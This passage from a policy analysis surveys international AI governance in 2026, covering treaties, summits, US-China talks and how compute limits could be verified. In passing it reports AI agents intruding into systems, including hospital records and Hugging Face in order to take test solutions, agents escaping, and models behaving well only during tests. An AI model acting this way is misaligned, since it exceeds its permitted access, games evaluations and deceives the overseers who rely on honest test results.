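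It also has large exemptions. Governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it doesn't cover national defence at all. It exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that broke into hospital records during a test might meet that condition, but it would be harder to argue that OpenAI's models met it when they took test solutions from Hugging Face.

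The Convention's rules are looser for companies than for public bodies. A government can apply the Convention's principles to companies directly, as Norway chose to do, or deal with the risks in some other way, as Ukraine chose to do. The EU says it will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act, so its ratification probably gives frontier developers no new duties.

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 countries and the EU as signatories to the Convention. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The United States and Britain had signed more than two years earlier, on the day it opened for signature. China had not signed. A new signatory may need a long time to prepare. After North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its government still had to analyse the Convention and compare it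 with national law, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција*.

The Convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, as Wahl notes in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member, so at least three member countries still have to ratify. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the Convention then takes effect on the first day of the next month. If all the missing ratifications had arrived on 15 December 2026, it would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

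### The meetings on the calendar

| Forum | Next known step | Binding text publicly proposed? |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Yearly report | No; the panel cannot prescribe policy |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | New York, 2027 | No |
| US–China dialogue | Leaders expected to meet at the Miami G20, December 2026 | No; "joint guardrails" undefined |
| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 | No |
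| G20 summit, Manchester | 27–28 November 2027 | No; Britain wants a "compact" but has not described its legal form |

The UN General Assembly created an expert panel on AI and a Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise research on civilian AI, much as the International AI Safety Report does, but the General Assembly appoints them. The United States voted against the appointments in February 2026. Governments met for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, where a Swiss minister called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). The Dialogue's chairs summarise the discussion. The General Assembly could open treaty negotiations, but it has not done so.

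The Geneva summit's two priorities are AI as "a driver of prosperity and progress for all" and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use, according to NDTV (2026). Switzerland wants to set up stable processes for international dialogue. That could help governments continue unfinished work from one summit to the next, which they mostly failed to do after Seoul.

### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's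 *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's version, neither government would have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

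Triolo also told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious incidents. China already had a reporting mandate by July 2025, but the United States still has no such federal law. American officials could therefore fail to alert Beijing to an incident because the developer had not told them about it.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the following week and then announced that they would adopt "joint guardrails". He gave no details or dates (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026). When NBC asked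 what the guardrails would be, Trump said the two leaders had not gone into definitions (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report relaying Reuters).

Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed the narrower principle that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the new understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

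### The Manchester Compact

Burnham has the most ambitious plan on the calendar. In September he said he would seek a single set of global principles and standards during Britain's G20 presidency, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. By the end of November he had four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street set out:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
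- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI is "a force for good", and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The guardrails on reporting and independent checks could become treaty duties fairly easily, because several laws already contain versions of them. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced model does what people want, so a government could promise only to require particular precautions. The last guardrail is too broad to enforce as it stands.

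The G20 is a poor place to make binding rules because it has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its declarations are political promises. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI as a race. Turobov takes this as evidence of real cooperation, but the cooperation required little of governments, since the group's 2019 AI Principles are explicitly non-binding.

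Burnham also needs American support. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The other members could adopt a text without him, as they did when the United States boycotted the 2025 summit in South Africa, but that text would not bind the country where most frontier developers are based. The leaders in Manchester could more realistically instruct officials to negotiate a short treaty on incident reporting by a set date.

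### Six months after Chernobyl

A nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Government experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in Vienna in July and August. States adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October.

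The negotiators could start from guidelines on the same subject that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in January 1985. The treaty also required little of governments. If an accident might send dangerous radiation across a border, the government has to tell the affected countries what happened, when and where. It does not have to run its reactors more safely or report accidents with nuclear weapons. Only three states had to join before the treaty took effect, and a state could join by signature alone.

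Governments took much longer to agree on preventing accidents. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl.

Some of these conditions hold for AI. An agreement could copy deadlines and definitions from the laws in California and New York and the EU's Code of Practice, although the American definitions are too narrow. But in 1986 governments owned or licensed every civilian reactor, so they were likely to hear about a serious accident, whereas a government may know nothing about an AI test inside a private company. Neighbouring countries could also measure radiation and use the wind direction to trace it back towards its source. By contrast, Hugging Face detected an intruder but did not know whose it was until OpenAI came forward.

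### The ozone agreements

Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. On 22 March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation on protecting the ozone layer but did not limit CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported the severe loss of ozone over Antarctica that became known as the ozone hole. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987, which entered into force on 1 January 1989.

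The last stages were quick, but the whole process took more than 14 years from the first warning. Governments started with a moderate rule that required them to cut consumption of the main CFCs by about half by the late 1990s, and made it stricter as the evidence and the substitutes improved. The Protocol lets its members tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty, and a similar provision would be useful for a compute threshold that goes out of date.

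Frontier AI has few large producers, as CFCs did. DuPont, the biggest CFC maker, came to support international limits in 1986, partly because it already faced restrictions in the United States and wanted its competitors to face them too. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar reasons to want rules that apply to everyone. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. An AI agreement could restrict trade in advanced chips in a similar way.

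The differences between AI and CFCs are probably more important than the similarities. Industry could develop other chemicals to cool a refrigerator, but there is no harmless substitute for a model whose value comes from being more capable than its rivals. CFCs also had little military importance. And the US government pushed for the Montreal limits, whereas the current administration wants to win the AI race.

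### What could other countries check?

Governments would be reluctant to limit their own developers without a way to detect cheating elsewhere. Large computing sites are the easiest thing to check because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could also compare sales records with the chips found at declared sites.

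The difficulty grows if a developer is patient. At the speed assumed earlier for the EU's threshold, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 83,000 chip-months on Nvidia's H100:

10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^21 operations per chip per month) ≈ 83,000

A developer would need about 28,000 chips, using roughly 40 megawatts with cooling, to finish in three months. With a year to finish, about 7,000 chips and 10 megawatts would be enough, and a site of that size looks like an ordinary data centre. Newer chips would need even less power.

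Finding a site also doesn't reveal whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training, so that inspectors could check whether the developer had described the work truthfully. This would require secure chips and access to the sites, and governments would worry that inspectors might steal the models.

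Incident notices are easier to check but only partly reliable, because a government can't prove that it has reported every incident. Victims and outside researchers can expose some omissions, as they did in 2026. Shared tests can show what a model can do. Britain and the United States have tested a Chinese open-weight model without needing China's permission, but Chinese institutes have no similar way to test closed American models.

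No method on this list would reliably detect a stolen copy of a model on a hard drive, a secret improvement in training methods or a model that behaves well only during tests. The national security exemptions in the Council of Europe's convention suggest that governments would keep their military systems out of any inspection.

### Can a smaller group begin?

There is a strong argument that an agreement to limit AI development must include both the United States and China. Almost all of the most capable models come from those two countries. If Britain, Japan and the EU alone agreed to pause training above some level, very little training would stop. American officials already oppose slowing down for fear that China would catch up. An agreement between the two governments, with checks that both trusted, could remove much of that fear. Other countries can't provide those checks, because they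 can't send inspectors into American or Chinese data centres without permission.

But the two governments may not be able to agree on much. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's limited results may be close to the most their relationship allows. The United States is ahead, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On 16 November, two days before the leaders gathered in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times.

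A smaller group would be enough to start sharing incident reports. Suppose the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia agreed on one definition of an escape and one reporting form. A developer that sold its models in any of these markets would report to one regulator, which would pass the warning to the others. If an agent got into an Australian website and the developer told the EU's AI Office, the office could warn Australia the same day. American and Chinese developers would have to take part to keep selling there, even if their governments stayed out.

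The group could also share testers. Burnham has offered to open AISI's expertise to other countries, which would help those that can't afford an institute of that size. Some members would also have influence over the supply of chips, since Dutch and Japanese companies make essential chipmaking equipment. Using that influence to force limits on the United States would be risky, because the same countries depend on American chips and models, and in many cases on American military protection.

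### How soon an agreement could take effect

The three treaties above give a rough range of dates if serious work begins at the end of the Manchester summit:

| Precedent | Time taken | Same pace from 28 November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification | 6 months from the accident to entry into force | May 2028 |
| Limits on CFCs | 45 months from the Vienna Convention to the Protocol's entry into force | September 2031 |
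| Council of Europe's AI convention | More than 54 months since talks began in April 2022 | After May 2032 |

The range is probably optimistic because it is based only on treaties that governments finished. Governments could start before Manchester, especially after a serious incident. The first row is plausible only for a short agreement on notification, and the second assumes that the United States and China both want limits.

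National law could still lag behind a treaty. On the fast estimate for Britain, developers would not have to report incidents until September 2028, unless ministers added a narrower duty to the cyber bill. If a notification treaty took effect in May 2028, then for four months Britain would have to warn other countries about escapes that developers did not yet have to report to the government.
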